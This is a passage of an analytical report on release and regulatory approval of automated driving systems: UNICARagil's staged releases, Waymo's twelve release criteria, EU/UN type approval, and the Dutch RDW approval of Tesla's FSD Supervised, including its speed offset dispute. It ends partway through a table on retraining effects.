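A vehicle can move to riskier kinds of use in stages, each with its own approval. Loba, Graubohm and Maurer (2024), in *Showcasing Automated Vehicle Prototypes*, describe how the German research project UNICARagil did this for four driverless prototypes:

| Stage | What the release allowed |
|---|---|
| 1 | A person drives the prototype on a test site at up to about 5 km/h |
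| 2 | A person drives it on a test site without that speed limit |
| 3 | The prototype drives itself in a controlled environment, with a safety driver |
| 4 | The team rehearses the demonstration without guests |
| 5 | The prototype drives in front of the public on a test track |

Developers released their own components and documented them, including each component's known limits and the dangers it could cause. Safety engineers compared this documentation with the safety requirements and sent it back if something did not match. An outside certification agency observed tests, reviewed the safety work and recommended for or against release. A release committee then judged the residual risk and decided whether the prototype could enter the next stage.

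The partners agreed in the concept phase which documents each stage would need, so they could see which unfinished work was delaying a release. Loba and colleagues found that requiring too much evidence in the early stages makes developers wait to test new functions, while requiring too little leaves the committee unable to tell whether the safeguards work.

The project was developing a "safe halt" function, but the safety engineers did not rely on it as a safeguard and treated it as another possible source of danger. Instead, marshals beside the track could stop a prototype by radio.

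In May 2023, the project showed all four prototypes to the public, and three of them carried passengers. The release documents for this stage ran to about 700 pages per prototype. Loba and colleagues warn the committee against relying on the agency's recommendation, which might be tempting with so much to read. They want the committee to review the documents thoroughly itself, to avoid confirmation bias.

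The process did not give the committee a measurable limit for acceptable risk, and Loba and colleagues call for a debate on how safe a prototype has to be. They do not report whether the committee ever refused a release, so it is hard to tell how strict the committee was. Most of the protection came from a closed track with marshals, which customers' cars do not have.

### Waymo's twelve criteria

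Waymo runs driverless taxis in several American cities. Its account is the most detailed one from a company that releases automated driving software again and again. Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues (2025), in *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk*, list the twelve criteria that Waymo uses to review each release candidate:

| Criterion | What Waymo examines |
|---|---|
| 1. System safety | Whether the team has completed its hazard analyses and reduced every risk that was above its target |
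| 2. Cybersecurity | How feasible an attack is, how much harm it could do, and whether the team has dealt with serious weaknesses |
| 3. Verification and validation | Whether each requirement has passed its tests, and how much risk comes from those that have not |
| 4. Collision avoidance testing | How the system handles conflicts that other road users cause, compared with a model of a good driver |
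| 5. Predicted collision risk | Expected collisions per million miles at each level of severity, compared with human drivers |
| 6. Impeded progress | How often cars stop or slow down improperly or get stranded, and for how long |
| 7. Rules of the road | Test scores and rates of violations, plus a closer look at selected events |
| 8. Vulnerable road users | Behaviour near pedestrians, cyclists, scooter riders and motorcyclists, using results from all the criteria |
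| 9. High severity | Performance in situations that could cause serious injury, and how often the team discovers new ones |
| 10. Conservative severity estimates | Whether the team has dealt with every relevant bug, judged by the worst harm it could plausibly cause |
| 11. Risk management | Whether the team has reviewed and approved all remaining risks above "very low", and met its deadlines for resolving them |
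| 12. Field safety | Whether the company can find new dangers in daily operation and suspend the service if necessary |

Some criteria, such as criterion 5, measure how the car drives, and others measure how thoroughly people have done their work, as criterion 11 mostly does. A release can apparently go ahead with open risks above "very low", as long as someone has reviewed and approved each one and the team is meeting its deadlines.

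The good driver in criterion 4 is a model that Waymo calls NIEON, for "non-impaired, eyes on conflict". It represents a sober driver who is already looking at the danger, a higher standard than the average driver. Waymo combines the results for each group of similar scenarios and sets a minimum score for the group.

A group score can hide individual failures, just as an average over frames can. If a group has 100 scenarios, and the system does better than the model in 30, equally well in 60 and worse in 10, better results outnumber worse ones by 20. The group may therefore pass, even if all 10 worse results involve children stepping out from behind parked cars. Criteria 8 and 9 should help find such a pattern because they require vulnerable road users and severe injuries to be examined separately.

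For criterion 5, Waymo adds up collisions and near misses from testing and earlier operation, and uses simulation to work out how some of them would have ended. Some of the data come from older software, which Favarò and colleagues accept if that version was approved and the data are still relevant to how the new version behaves. They say that confidence in the prediction depends on the kind of data. Including older data makes rare events easier to study, but not faults that are new in this version.

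### How Waymo combines the results

Senior staff at Waymo assess the twelve results by considering measurements and expert judgements together, and they give some criteria more weight than others. They do not convert the results into one number; Favarò and colleagues argue that nobody can yet add up such different risks mathematically. New criteria usually start as background information and later become part of the formal review. Waymo separately reviews whether its operations staff are ready for the release and can handle incidents.

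Three levels of people take part:

| Who | Before the evaluation | When a release is ready for review |
|---|---|---|
| Owners of the methods | Propose targets | Report on the release and present their results |
| Safety Framework Steering Committee | Reviews the proposals and issues guidance on targets | Weighs all the reports and drafts a recommendation |
| Safety Board | Approves or changes the targets | Decides on the release and how to introduce it |

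Missing one target does not automatically stop a release at Waymo. No criterion outranks the others, and a single failed indicator seldom leads the company to conclude that the risk is unreasonable. Favarò and colleagues say that individual events have blocked whole deployments or restricted active ones, but they do not describe them.

Some flexibility makes sense. If an acceptable release had a 5 per cent chance of missing each of the twelve targets through bad luck, and the misses were unrelated, it would have a 46 per cent chance of missing at least one (1 − 0.95¹²). If every miss stopped a release, Waymo would then reject almost half of its acceptable releases.

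A board may get used to excusing missed targets. ISO's rule for known problems would help prevent this. Under it, the board could approve a release that missed a target only if someone explained in writing why the risk was still acceptable and another person reviewed the explanation.

### Limiting the first miles

The Safety Board also decides how Waymo rolls out a release. It can exclude a new condition such as denser fog, start with part of the fleet, cap the total mileage, or allow fewer miles in cities where weather makes performance less certain.

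These limits reduce harm, but they are not a good way to find rare faults. The retrained detector in the earlier example caused a dangerous event every 500,000 km. If the company limits the first stage to 50,000 km, the chance of such an event in that stage is about 10 per cent. Without a limit, a fleet that drove 5 million km before anyone corrected the fault would have about ten. But there is a 90 per cent chance that the first stage ends without an event, and the company then expands the service with the fault still in the software. Near misses are more common than collisions, so the company should look for those too.

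Waymo already worked in stages five years earlier, according to *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (Waymo, 2020). In a new area, people first drove the cars. The cars then drove themselves with a trained operator on board, and only later without one. By September 2020, the cars had driven more than 20 million miles in self-driving mode, only 74,000 of them driverless.

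Even 74,000 miles without a collision would show only that the collision rate was below about one per 25,000 miles, by the zero-failure rule. Waymo therefore relied heavily on supervised driving and simulation. When an operator took over, engineers simulated what the car would have done otherwise.

The 2020 account already described a Safety Board of executives from the safety, engineering and product teams. It said that Waymo set performance criteria before a launch and then used expert judgement to combine the results. The 2025 paper adds the list of twelve criteria and explains what the method owners and the Steering Committee do. Its criterion 6 includes the collisions that a stopped or slow car might cause, whereas in 2020 Waymo discussed delays mainly as a problem for passengers.

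### What carmakers and suppliers publish

Carmakers could not copy this process unchanged for driver assistance. Waymo owns its fleet and can take cars off the road immediately, while a carmaker has no control over how far its customers drive. A carmaker could start with employees' cars or a single country, but it would find out about many problems later than Waymo does. It would also need a criterion for whether drivers keep watching the road and take over in time, which Waymo's process lacks because its cars have no driver.

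How carmakers make release decisions is largely unknown. They keep their release processes internal, so Loba and colleagues could not use them as a model for their prototypes.

Suppliers publish more about their safety documents than about how they decide on release. Synopsys' *Achieving Systematic ASIL D ISO 26262 Compliance for Automotive SoCs* describes a development process for automotive chip designs that generally produces more than 80 safety documents and other work products, with separate review, audit and assessment reports for each phase. ZVEI describes the usual practice at suppliers, where project members review each other's documents, auditors often come from the quality department, and an independent assessor judges the result. The carmaker then examines the supplier's safety work as well.

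The carmaker's examination is essential because a supplier can only show that its part meets the requirements it received. Suppose a camera meets its requirement to detect pedestrians at 50 metres, but the car needs 70 metres to stop. The supplier's assessor may be right to accept the camera, but the carmaker's assessor should still reject the braking function. ISO therefore requires the carmaker's assessor to consider the supplier's assessment and then judge the complete function in the intended car.

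Neither Synopsys nor ZVEI gives a maximum rate of missed pedestrians or explains who decides when missing a target would delay a launch. AUMOVIO's published rules for AI-written code end when a developer commits a change, well before any launch decision.

These accounts differ in how much actual practice they document. Loba and colleagues report a process that the project carried out, but their view that it would suit other vehicles and organisations is still a prediction. Favarò and colleagues describe criteria that Waymo uses, but do not publish the scores, missed targets or board decision for any release. Muthu's gates are a proposal, and ISO's standard sets out what companies should do without providing evidence that they do it.

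### When a company sets its own pass mark

The main objection to all these schemes is that the company judges itself by a standard it chooses. At Waymo, the Safety Board approves both the targets and the releases. Favarò and colleagues leave the targets out of their paper, but cite other publications on how Waymo sets some of them. They say that industry and regulators should eventually agree on minimum values, but first need to agree on what to measure. Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* says that no other developer of self-driving cars has published this much detail about its safety processes. Even so, outsiders cannot use the twelve criteria to check a release without knowing the targets.

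The people who decide may also be under pressure to launch. Waymo's 2020 board included product executives, who would normally be responsible for getting new services to customers. This does not show that they put the launch first, and they may know things about the service that safety engineers do not. But the drawbacks of a delay are visible immediately, whereas an unsafe release may cause no harm for months.

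ISO lists warning signs of a poor safety culture. In such a company, cost and schedule always come before safety, managers "stack the deck" when they choose reviewers, and colleagues treat people who disagree as troublemakers. Legal liability gives managers a reason to resist pressure to put cost and schedule first, though courts usually step in only after someone has been hurt. ZVEI points out that, under German law, individuals can be personally liable for gross negligence, and that unsafe products can lead to prison.

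Waymo's main safeguard is to set or reconfirm its targets before each evaluation, so that nobody can lower one after seeing a bad result. This helps less than it seems to, because the board can still approve a release that misses a target. Outsiders also have to trust that the targets came first. A company could prove the timing without publishing the targets by giving an auditor a dated copy before testing starts. The auditor could then report how many targets the release missed and whether the board explained each miss.

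Independent reviewers are another safeguard. The people who write Waymo's safety case did not develop or carry out the methods it describes, and another internal reviewer checks their work for bias. This resembles the independence between departments in ISO 26262. But Favarò and colleagues do not say that these reviewers can stop a release, whereas under ISO 26262 a team whose work is rejected must correct it and have it assessed again.

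An outside assessor is not the company's employee but is still paid by it. Kugler Maag Cie insists that payment must not depend on a favourable report and that nobody may tell the assessor what to conclude. Even then, an assessor who often rejects products may get less work, because the company chooses whom to hire next time. A carmaker could reduce this problem by appointing an assessor for several years and having them report directly to the board.

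An outside audit works best if the auditor can see the test data and publish any disagreement. If the report is confidential, the company can decide whether anyone else learns of a problem. A government authority whose approval is required by law has more power than a hired auditor because it can stop the company from selling the car.

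## What does an outside authority check before a system may be sold?

An authority's power to stop a launch depends on the country. In the European Union, a manufacturer needs type approval, a government authority's permission, before it can sell a new vehicle or a regulated system. In the United States, manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards, and the regulator checks afterwards. RDW, the Dutch vehicle authority, explained this difference in April 2026 when it approved Full Self-Driving (Supervised), a driver-assistance system that Tesla has developed since 2020 and was already selling in the United States.

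Self-certification lets a company release software as soon as it passes the company's own approval gate. If the software is dangerous, the danger may first become apparent when it puts other road users at risk. The federal standards also contain few requirements for how well a driver-assistance system must drive, so a manufacturer can truthfully certify a car while providing little evidence about the software that steers it.

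Type approval delays the product, and the delay protects people only if the authority finds something the company missed or ignored. The authority can also learn from countries that allowed the system earlier. Tesla's *Article 39*, the evidence file for its European application, reports almost 2 billion miles driven with the system in 2025, before any European customer could use it.

These are the main sets of rules:

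| Rules | What they cover | Who decides before sale | What the manufacturer has to show |
|---|---|---|---|
| US federal standards | All new vehicles | The manufacturer | The vehicle meets the existing standards |
| UN Regulation 171 | Driver assistance | A type-approval authority | The driver stays attentive and can take over |
| UN Regulation 185 | Automated driving | A type-approval authority | The system is safe without a driver, and the company manages safety properly |
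| UN Global Technical Regulation 26 | Automated driving | Depends on national law | Much the same as under Regulation 185 |
| China's mandatory standard | Driver assistance | The Chinese authorities | The system passes set tests and monitors the driver |

### What the rules require

UN Regulation 171 treats the driver as the main safeguard. The system must check that the driver is paying attention and give increasingly strong warnings if not. Electrek (2026) describes these warnings as a mix of visual, audible and haptic signals. It also describes a duty to report safety-critical incidents and, at least once a year, the system's performance. The regulation limits what the system may do, such as how sharply it may corner and when it may start a lane change without being told to. The authority examines the manufacturer's safety documents, tests the car on a track and on public roads, and can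 accept some simulation results.

A driver assistance system can pass even if it makes mistakes that would be unacceptable without a driver. The authority therefore has to judge whether real drivers will notice those mistakes in time, which is much harder to test than a braking distance.

Systems covered by Regulation 185 cannot rely on the driver in this way, so the manufacturer must present a safety case showing that the system drives at least as well as a competent and careful human. The authority audits the manufacturer's safety management system (its company-wide processes and responsibilities for safety), assesses the safety case and runs its own tests. Monitoring continues after the sale. The EU's rules for automated driving already combine a safety management system with traffic scenarios, an assessment of the safety concept and reports from cars in use.

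Global Technical Regulation 26, which the UN adopted in June 2026, sets much the same requirements under a separate treaty whose members include the United States and China. A country that voted for it must start adopting it into national law, but may still let manufacturers certify themselves. An official assessor in one country could therefore review a safety case that nobody outside the company reviews in another, at least until something goes wrong.

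China's standard takes effect on 1 January 2027. The government's 2025 draft covers everything from simple lane keeping to systems that follow a navigation route through a city. It requires these systems to detect when the driver's hands leave the wheel or the driver's eyes leave the road, and to record data for investigators. It also prescribes track and road tests. Fixed tests make it easier to tell whether a car has passed, but they also let manufacturers tune their systems to the tests, a problem Euro NCAP has been trying to solve.

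The EU AI Act affects vehicles mostly indirectly. It exempts AI in vehicles that already need type approval from most of its duties for high-risk systems. Instead, when the European Commission writes new vehicle rules, it must take into account the Act's requirements on matters such as risk management, data quality and human oversight. A pedestrian detector therefore needs no separate approval under the Act.

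### Why Tesla needed an exemption

FSD Supervised steers, brakes, changes lanes and turns at junctions, in towns and on motorways, while the driver watches. It uses eight cameras and a neural network trained on human driving. The system could not get an ordinary approval because it conflicts with several parts of Regulation 171.

Article 39 of the EU's type-approval regulation allows exemptions for new technology. According to Traficom (2026), Finland's transport agency, the manufacturer must show that the technology is at least as safe and protects the environment at least as well as the current requirements demand. This is a version of the "globally at least as good" principle. One country's authority can grant a provisional approval for its own territory, and other countries may recognise it. A committee of all the member states then votes on whether the approval should apply throughout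 the EU. Ford used this route before Tesla and has an Article 39 approval for hands-off driving on motorways.

Tesla asked for five exemptions. The first two concern the same functions on different kinds of road, so they share a row here:

| What Tesla wants the system to be allowed to do | Evidence from Tesla | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Start manoeuvres without asking the driver to hold the wheel, on highways and other roads | 40 to 69 per cent fewer major collisions than manually driven Teslas with active safety features | Whether drivers used the system on easier trips |
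| Start a manoeuvre even if the driver seems inattentive | Only 2.5 per cent of 513 million lane changes came within 7 seconds of an attention warning | How safe those 13 million lane changes were |
| Exceed the limit on sideways acceleration | 55 to 75 per cent fewer events of 3 metres per second squared or more than in manual driving | Whether it is safe when the system does exceed the limit |
| Exceed the detected speed limit to match the traffic | At or below the median speed of nearby traffic in 98 per cent of high-speed cases | The danger to people who are not part of that traffic |

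The lane-change figures also come from North America, with the driver-monitoring system that Tesla uses there. For Europe, Tesla reports that over 90 per cent of drivers in its engineering vehicles checked a mirror, window or screen before the car crossed the lane line. Tesla takes this as confirmation that the system does not make drivers complacent, but professional testers probably watch a system more closely than ordinary drivers do.

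Tesla is only partly convincing when it argues that its neural network is incompatible with "traditional rules-based, deterministic regulations" because it chooses a path by weighing probabilities. Traficom agrees that some current rules do not fit a single system that does everything, because they assume separate functions such as lane keeping and lane changing. But a limit on speed or sideways acceleration applies to what the car does, however the software decided to do it. Conventional code can enforce such a limit on the network's output, as the command limiters described earlier do. Tesla itself later lowered the system's speed margin in a software update.

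### Safer cars or easier trips?

Tesla's main collision study compares FSD Supervised with people driving Teslas by hand in North America. It separates results by road type, but Tesla acknowledges that it cannot control for traffic density, weather, time of day or the difficulty of the situation. Drivers may switch the system on when driving is easy and take over when it gets hard.

Suppose, for example, that cars have one collision per million km in good conditions and six in bad ones, with or without the system. If 90 per cent of the kilometres driven with the system are in good conditions, but only 60 per cent of those driven manually are, the rates are 1.5 collisions per million km with the system and 3.0 without it. The system appears to halve the collision rate although it makes no difference.

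The real gap between good and bad conditions may be smaller, in which case some of the 40 to 69 per cent would be a genuine improvement. Tesla correctly describes the results as "observational associations", not proof of cause. Elsewhere in the file it says, less carefully, that the evidence "demonstrates equivalent or superior safety".

The number of automatic emergency brakings was 74 to 84 per cent lower with the system on, which could mean that the car gets into fewer dangerous situations. However, the number also leaves out dangerous situations that the car does not detect. If emergency braking uses the same cameras as the system, a pedestrian whom both functions miss will not trigger it.

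The European evidence has fewer of these problems, but there is much less of it. Tesla's engineering cars drove 793,000 miles (about 1.28 million km) in eight European countries with no collision "due to FSD (Supervised) performance". By the zero-failure rule, this shows that such collisions happen less than about once per 425,000 km when test drivers are ready to step in. Tesla also counted more than 230,000 encounters with junctions, crossings and similar features on fixed routes in six cities, without a safety-critical event. The system passed 98.9 per cent of 6,974 roundabout tests and failed about 77.

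### RDW's eighteen months

RDW considered more than these figures. Its *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised*, from June 2026, describes more than 18 months of assessment, with over 3,000 hours of testing and more than 1,000 test runs. RDW's testers drove on tracks and public roads, including busy city streets, and in extreme weather. The assessment also used data from 1.8 million km of driving with the system in Europe. RDW checked how Tesla had collected its data, and its own data experts reviewed Tesla's statistical analysis.

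The testing goes far beyond reading the manufacturer's documents. At an average of 50 km/h, 3,000 hours would cover 150,000 km, enough to expose a fault that occurs every 10,000 km. Track tests can also create dangerous situations that ordinary driving rarely produces, so the distance understates their value. But the tests could easily miss a fault that occurs once in a million kilometres. RDW does not state how many serious events occurred in the 1.8 million km of European data. If there were none, that would show a rate below one per 600,000 km.

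RDW also has not published its test list, the failures it found or the limits it applied. It says it cannot always disclose such details because manufacturers share commercially sensitive information. Outsiders can therefore see how much work RDW did but not how close the system came to failing.

Tesla also put pressure on the process. In November 2025, after Tesla posted about the application on X, RDW said that Tesla was expected to demonstrate in February 2026 that the system met the standards. The approval came on 10 April. *Tesla leaned on Dutch regulator to ease its FSD review, emails show* (Lambert, 2026) describes emails obtained by Reuters in which Tesla pushed RDW to scale back its review and objected to a bill of €365,000. The length of the assessment suggests that RDW did not simply give in. But a company that pays for its own assessment has a reason to want less of it, whether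 the assessor is a consultant or a public authority.

NL Times' *Researchers say Tesla overstated self-driving safety claim in Dutch approval process* (2026) reports that Reuters found Tesla had given RDW its self-published safety statistics, which independent researchers called misleading marketing. RDW denied that Tesla had misled it, according to NL Times' *Dutch regulator rejects claims Tesla misled regulators on self-driving safety data* (2026). RDW said it had compared test vehicles using the system in Europe with recent Teslas that did not have it.

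That comparison avoids the differences between American and European roads, but it may introduce a difference between drivers. If professional testers drove the first group and ordinary customers the second, the testers' skill and attention would make the system look better. RDW does not say whether it corrected for this.

### "Safer" and "at least as safe"

In April, RDW wrote that strict monitoring of the driver made the system "safer than other driver assistance systems". The June explanation has almost the same sentence but describes the system as "at least as safe as other driver assistance systems". RDW did not explain the change. The later wording is closer to the legal test, which requires only equivalent safety.

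Showing that a system is safer requires a collision rate that is lower than the comparison rate by more than chance could explain. To show that it is at least as safe, a team normally decides in advance how much worse the system could be without the difference mattering, then shows that it is no worse than that. RDW has published neither the two rates nor such a margin, so outsiders cannot check either claim.

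It is also unclear what the system should be compared with, because the parties use different standards:

| Source of the comparison | What FSD Supervised has to match or beat |
|---|---|
| Article 39 | The safety that the current requirements provide |
| RDW's data analysis | Recent Teslas without the system |
| RDW's public statements | Other driver-assistance systems |
| Tesla's collision study | Manually driven Teslas, with and without active safety features |
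| European Transport Safety Council | Cars that have only the crash-avoidance technology that EU law requires |

A good result in the second row does not guarantee one in the third. A Tesla with the system could have fewer collisions than one without it and still have more than a BMW whose driver-assistance system works only on motorways. RDW may have made that comparison, but it does not mention one in its account.

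### 24 million kilometres without "relevant incidents"

RDW reported that by mid-June, nearly 40,000 Dutch cars had driven about 24 million km with the system installed "without any relevant incidents". If that means zero events, the zero-failure rule gives a 95 per cent upper bound on the event rate of 3 per 24 million km, or one event per 8 million km.

RDW does not define a relevant incident. The record is remarkable if the term includes every time a driver had to swerve or brake to prevent a crash, but much less so if it includes only serious crashes that RDW blames on the system. The distance RDW gives is also for cars "equipped with" the system, so some of it may be manual driving, which would weaken the bound further.

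Even with a clear definition, the result would apply to the driver and the system together. Suppose the system makes a dangerous error every 100,000 km and drivers fail to correct one in a thousand. In 24 million km, it would make 240 errors and drivers would miss 0.24 on average, which leaves a 79 per cent chance of no incident. A system that almost never makes a mistake could produce the same record, but the error-prone system would be much more dangerous once drivers started paying less attention.

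The cars had also averaged only 600 km each, over less than ten weeks. That is too little time to find out whether drivers grow careless after months of smooth driving.

The figure provides almost no information about deaths. RAND's calculation used the American rate of about 1.1 deaths per 100 million miles, which is higher than the Dutch rate. At the American rate, 24 million km (15 million miles) of ordinary driving would result in an average of 0.16 deaths, with an 85 per cent chance of none. If the system tripled the death rate, the chance of no deaths would still be 61 per cent. The cars would have to drive about 440 million km without a death, 18 times as far, to show with 95 per cent confidence that their death rate is no higher than the American one.

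RDW repeated its positive assessment in December. NodoZone's *La RDW hace balance del FSD de Tesla en Países Bajos* (2026) reports no relevant incidents requiring RDW's intervention since April. That may be a narrower claim than June's, because an incident could be relevant without leading the authority to act. RDW didn't update the distance driven or say how often drivers had to take over. Tesla has to report to RDW every month instead of once a year, so RDW probably has better data than it has published.

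### Can the driver take over in time?

Traficom described its overall view of the system as positive and found that it often made safer decisions than a human. Its main doubt was about the driver, on whom overall safety depends.

If FSD Supervised steers the wrong way, the driver has to keep watching the traffic while reaching for a wheel that may be turning. Drivers using hands-on systems are already holding the wheel. Some Teslas have an unusually shaped wheel that is harder to grab. Tesla's manual warns that the car may suddenly make unexpected manoeuvres.

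In the earlier lane example, a wrong steering command of 3 metres per second squared took the car out of its lane in about 0.75 seconds. Few drivers could reliably notice the error, reach the wheel and correct it in that time. Tesla asked for permission to exceed 3 metres per second squared. Most errors are probably gentler, but the authority has to consider the sudden ones too.

Traficom also examined slippery roads and overtaking on two-way roads with bends and hills, where a camera cannot see far ahead. A Dutch city and a Finnish country road place very different demands on the system, so RDW's tests cannot establish how well it performs in every member state. Traficom had allowed Tesla's own drivers to test in Finland for several years, but in June it was still reviewing the documents with Tesla and RDW.

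The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), an independent organisation in Brussels, is more sceptical. In an April letter to the European Commission, *Ensuring transparent and inclusive EU policy making for assisted driving systems* (2026), it asked for public evidence on how hands-off driving affects reaction times. It also asked how the monitoring system responds if the driver is holding a phone, whether RDW had tested the car at night, and how RDW had assessed the risk that drivers come to trust the system too much over weeks and months. American investigators had concluded in March that overreliance on driver assistance contributed to two fatal crashes.

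According to RDW's published answer, sensors continuously check whether the driver's eyes are on the road and whether the driver's hands are free to take the wheel. If the driver keeps ignoring the warnings, the system becomes unavailable for a while. This safeguard is sensible, but RDW's answer does not show how well it works. A camera is much better at detecting whether a driver is looking at the road than whether the driver is paying attention to it.

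ETSC also pointed to American investigations into FSD running red lights and failing to warn drivers when camera visibility is poor. RDW had said in April that the American and European versions are not comparable. If so, both the investigations and the hundreds of millions of American miles in Tesla's application are weak evidence about the European software. To be consistent, RDW must rely on European evidence, as it says it did.

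In one of its arguments, ETSC calls for proof that the system improves safety beyond what mandatory features such as automatic emergency braking already achieve, and it cites research that found no convincing evidence of such a benefit. The law doesn't require this proof, because equivalent safety is enough under Article 39. But RDW itself raised the question of added benefit by saying that correct use of the system contributes positively to road safety. That claim covers only correct use, and an authority also has to consider what happens when people use the system badly.

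### Permission to speed

The most successful objection was to the "speed offset", a feature much simpler than the neural network. Drivers could set it to let the car exceed the detected speed limit by up to 50 per cent. The offset differs from the function in Tesla's fifth exemption request, in which the system itself adapts its speed to the surrounding traffic.

According to GoAuto (2026), the Swedish Transport Administration said that allowing automated systems to break speed limits systematically would undermine the law and the expected safety benefits. It recommended that the EU committee vote against the approval unless Tesla removed the feature. The Swedish Transport Agency, a separate body that handles type approval, also raised concerns with Tesla and RDW, including at a meeting in June.

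Traficom reported two reasons for keeping the margin. The system sometimes misreads a speed limit, so the driver needs a way to correct it, and Tesla argued that a car driving exactly at the limit could disrupt faster traffic. The first reason is weak. If the car reads an 80 km/h limit as 50, the driver needs an extra 60 per cent, which even the old margin did not allow. If it reads the limit correctly, the same setting lets the driver speed. A driver can also correct a misread limit by pressing the accelerator.

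In September, ETSC's *Tesla FSD speed offset function breaches UN and EU rules* (2026) called on member states to reject both speed functions. A breach alone does not decide the matter, because Article 39 allows exceptions. But the summary of Tesla's five requests mentions only the automatic adjustment, not the margin that the driver sets. If RDW granted no exemption for the margin, ETSC's legal argument would be much stronger.

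RDW approved a lower margin of 10 per cent in November. These figures compare cars in a 50 km/h zone that start braking at the same point, at 8 metres per second squared:

| Margin | Speed | Braking distance | Speed where the first car stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 km/h | 12 m | 0 |
| 10 per cent | 55 km/h | 15 m | 23 km/h |
| 50 per cent | 75 km/h | 27 m | 56 km/h |

A pedestrian standing 12 metres ahead would therefore be safe from the first car, but the third would hit them at more than the legal speed limit. The new margin removes most of that danger, though 23 km/h is still enough to injure someone. The Swedish Transport Administration wanted no margin at all.

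The margin now returns to zero every time the driver starts the car. 凤凰网's *荷兰RDW批准特斯拉欧洲FSD调整* (2026), a Chinese news report on RDW's announcement, adds that other speed functions are off by default. RDW concluded that the changes would not harm the way the car drives and that the existing approval document could stay unchanged, so the approval that once covered a margin of 50 per cent now covers one of 10 per cent.

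Two weeks later, RDW approved further limits (San Vicente, 2026, *Fini les excès de vitesse, Tesla met à jour son FSD*). Drivers now have to hold the wheel when driving above 130 km/h. Tesla also renamed the system Tesla Assisted Driving, after critics complained that the name "Full Self-Driving" misled people about what it could do.

Formally, Tesla made these decisions itself. *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%* (Afonso, 2026) notes that Tesla requested the November changes, and RDW has said that the new name was the company's initiative. But a Reuters report in Claims Journal, *France to Support Authorization of Tesla's Assisted Driving Technology at EU Level* (2026), says that Tesla acted after pressure from France, Germany and other countries. The other governments therefore brought about changes that RDW's 18-month assessment had not. They did not need better test data, because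 anyone could see the 50 per cent margin in the settings.

### Recognition by other countries

ETSC's *Tesla “FSD (Supervised)”* (2026) reports that Belgium, Denmark, Estonia and Lithuania had accepted the Dutch approval by 12 June, two months after RDW granted it. That day, ETSC wrote to the transport ministers of nearly all the other countries and urged them to wait for evidence from Dutch roads. By December, twelve EU countries, including the Netherlands, had permitted the system, most recently Italy.

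Twelve approvals can all rest on one assessment, because a country that recognises RDW's decision may rely entirely on RDW's tests. A mistake in those tests would then affect every country that accepted them. Mutual recognition avoids much repeated work, which is reasonable for a headlamp that behaves the same way everywhere. It is riskier for a learned system, whose performance can change with unfamiliar signs, road markings or weather.

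The larger countries took longer. *Germany backs EU approval of Tesla's driver-assistance software* (Stan, 2026) reports that Germany's transport minister backed EU-wide approval in October, while Tesla offered to change the name. Germany also wanted the 10 per cent limit on speeding. France opposed the system in its original form, then announced in September that it would run its own tests. On 4 December, its transport minister said France would vote in favour. France has asked Tesla for closer monitoring on French roads and a quick response to drivers' feedback.

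### The vote due on 15 December

As of 5 December 2026, the member states had not voted. Their representatives in the Technical Committee – Motor Vehicles meet on 15 December, and the agenda lists a possible vote. Approval requires at least 15 of the 27 countries, representing at least 65 per cent of the EU's population. Fifteen small countries would not meet the population requirement, so the support of Germany, France and Italy makes approval much more likely.

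An EU-wide release is not certain, because the details are still under discussion. The Netherlands submitted a revised list of changes on 10 November. Jakobi's *Tesla Assisted Driving* cites a letter in which the Commission says that everyone involved still thinks technical changes are needed before such a release. If the proposal fails, the existing national approvals will expire after six months, and drivers in those countries will lose the function.

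If it succeeds, Article 40 requires the Commission to start adapting the general rules to the new technology. Traficom expects this to take about two years, after which manufacturers other than Tesla could offer similar systems without an exemption. ETSC objects that a closed committee would in effect be deciding the future of hands-off driving on all kinds of roads. It wants public discussions to reach a consensus before any vote.

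The objection to secrecy is strong. The committee could publish the evidence for each exemption, with genuine trade secrets removed, and let outside experts respond before the vote. Requiring a consensus goes too far, because any determined opponent could then indefinitely block a new system, including one that would save lives. A better condition would require RDW to define "relevant incident" and publish the distance driven with the system on, the number of crashes and how often drivers had to take over. RDW already receives monthly reports from Tesla, so it could probably do this without new tests.

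## When does a software update need a new approval?

ISO/PAS 8800 requires re-approval of every modified AI system. A government authority gets involved only if the change affects the vehicle's type approval, and the manufacturer is the first to judge whether it does. For example, RDW left Tesla's approval document unchanged when the company cut its speed margin.

### Edited code and retrained models

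If engineers change the braking threshold from 1.5 to 1.7 seconds before a collision, they can compare the two versions line by line, list every function that uses the threshold, and predict that the car will brake earlier and somewhat more often. The change may still have side effects, but the engineers know where to look for them.

Now suppose the detector misses people at night in the rain, so the team adds 20,000 images of such scenes and retrains it. Training adjusts numbers that the network uses for all detections. This is meant to reduce the total error, but it may increase errors on one kind of pedestrian while reducing them on another. The team can't tell from the changed numbers which pedestrians the car now misses. Even retraining on the same images can lead to different mistakes, because training usually involves random choices, such as the order of the images.

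Engineers can freeze most of the network and retrain only the last layers. This usually limits the change, but every detection still passes through those layers, so they can't assume that any result is unchanged.

The problem is worst when a single network does the whole driving task. If a team retrains such a network to handle roundabouts better, the retraining may also change how it brakes for pedestrians, because nothing in the network's structure prevents this. In October 2026, Japan proposed that UN experts examine single-network systems, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a website that tracks vehicle rules. Japan's concerns include how hard it is to reproduce the network's behaviour and find the cause of an accident.

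### The change request and impact analysis

An update starts with a change request, which records what should change and why. For the night-time fault, the request should also state how many of the missed pedestrians the new version has to detect. Otherwise, the team can declare the fault fixed after any improvement.

In the impact analysis, engineers then work out which claims in the safety case the change could make false:

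| Change | Evidence that can usually stay | Evidence the team has to renew |
|---|---|---|
| Different braking threshold | Detector results | Tests of when the car brakes, including needless braking |
| Retrained detector | Hazard analysis and brake controller tests | All detector results, the monitor's catch rate and tests of the whole function |
| New camera | Brake controller tests | Proof that the data matches the camera, and everything in the row above |
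| Use on new kinds of road | Tests of parts that work the same on any road | Hazard analysis, data requirements and all results that depend on the road |

The monitor's catch rate depends on the kinds of errors the detector makes, so an update to the detector can change it. This is easy to overlook because the monitor itself has not changed.

### A better average and a worse subgroup

Regression tests check that whatever worked before an update still works. They should include every scenario in which an earlier update fixed a fault, since retraining can bring the fault back. The team also runs the old and new versions on the same recorded drives, so that differences in traffic or weather can't affect the comparison.

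These invented results are for 100,000 encounters with pedestrians:

| Group | Encounters | Missed by old version | Fixed | Newly missed | Missed by new version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| On foot, by day | 80,000 | 800 | 450 | 130 | 480 |
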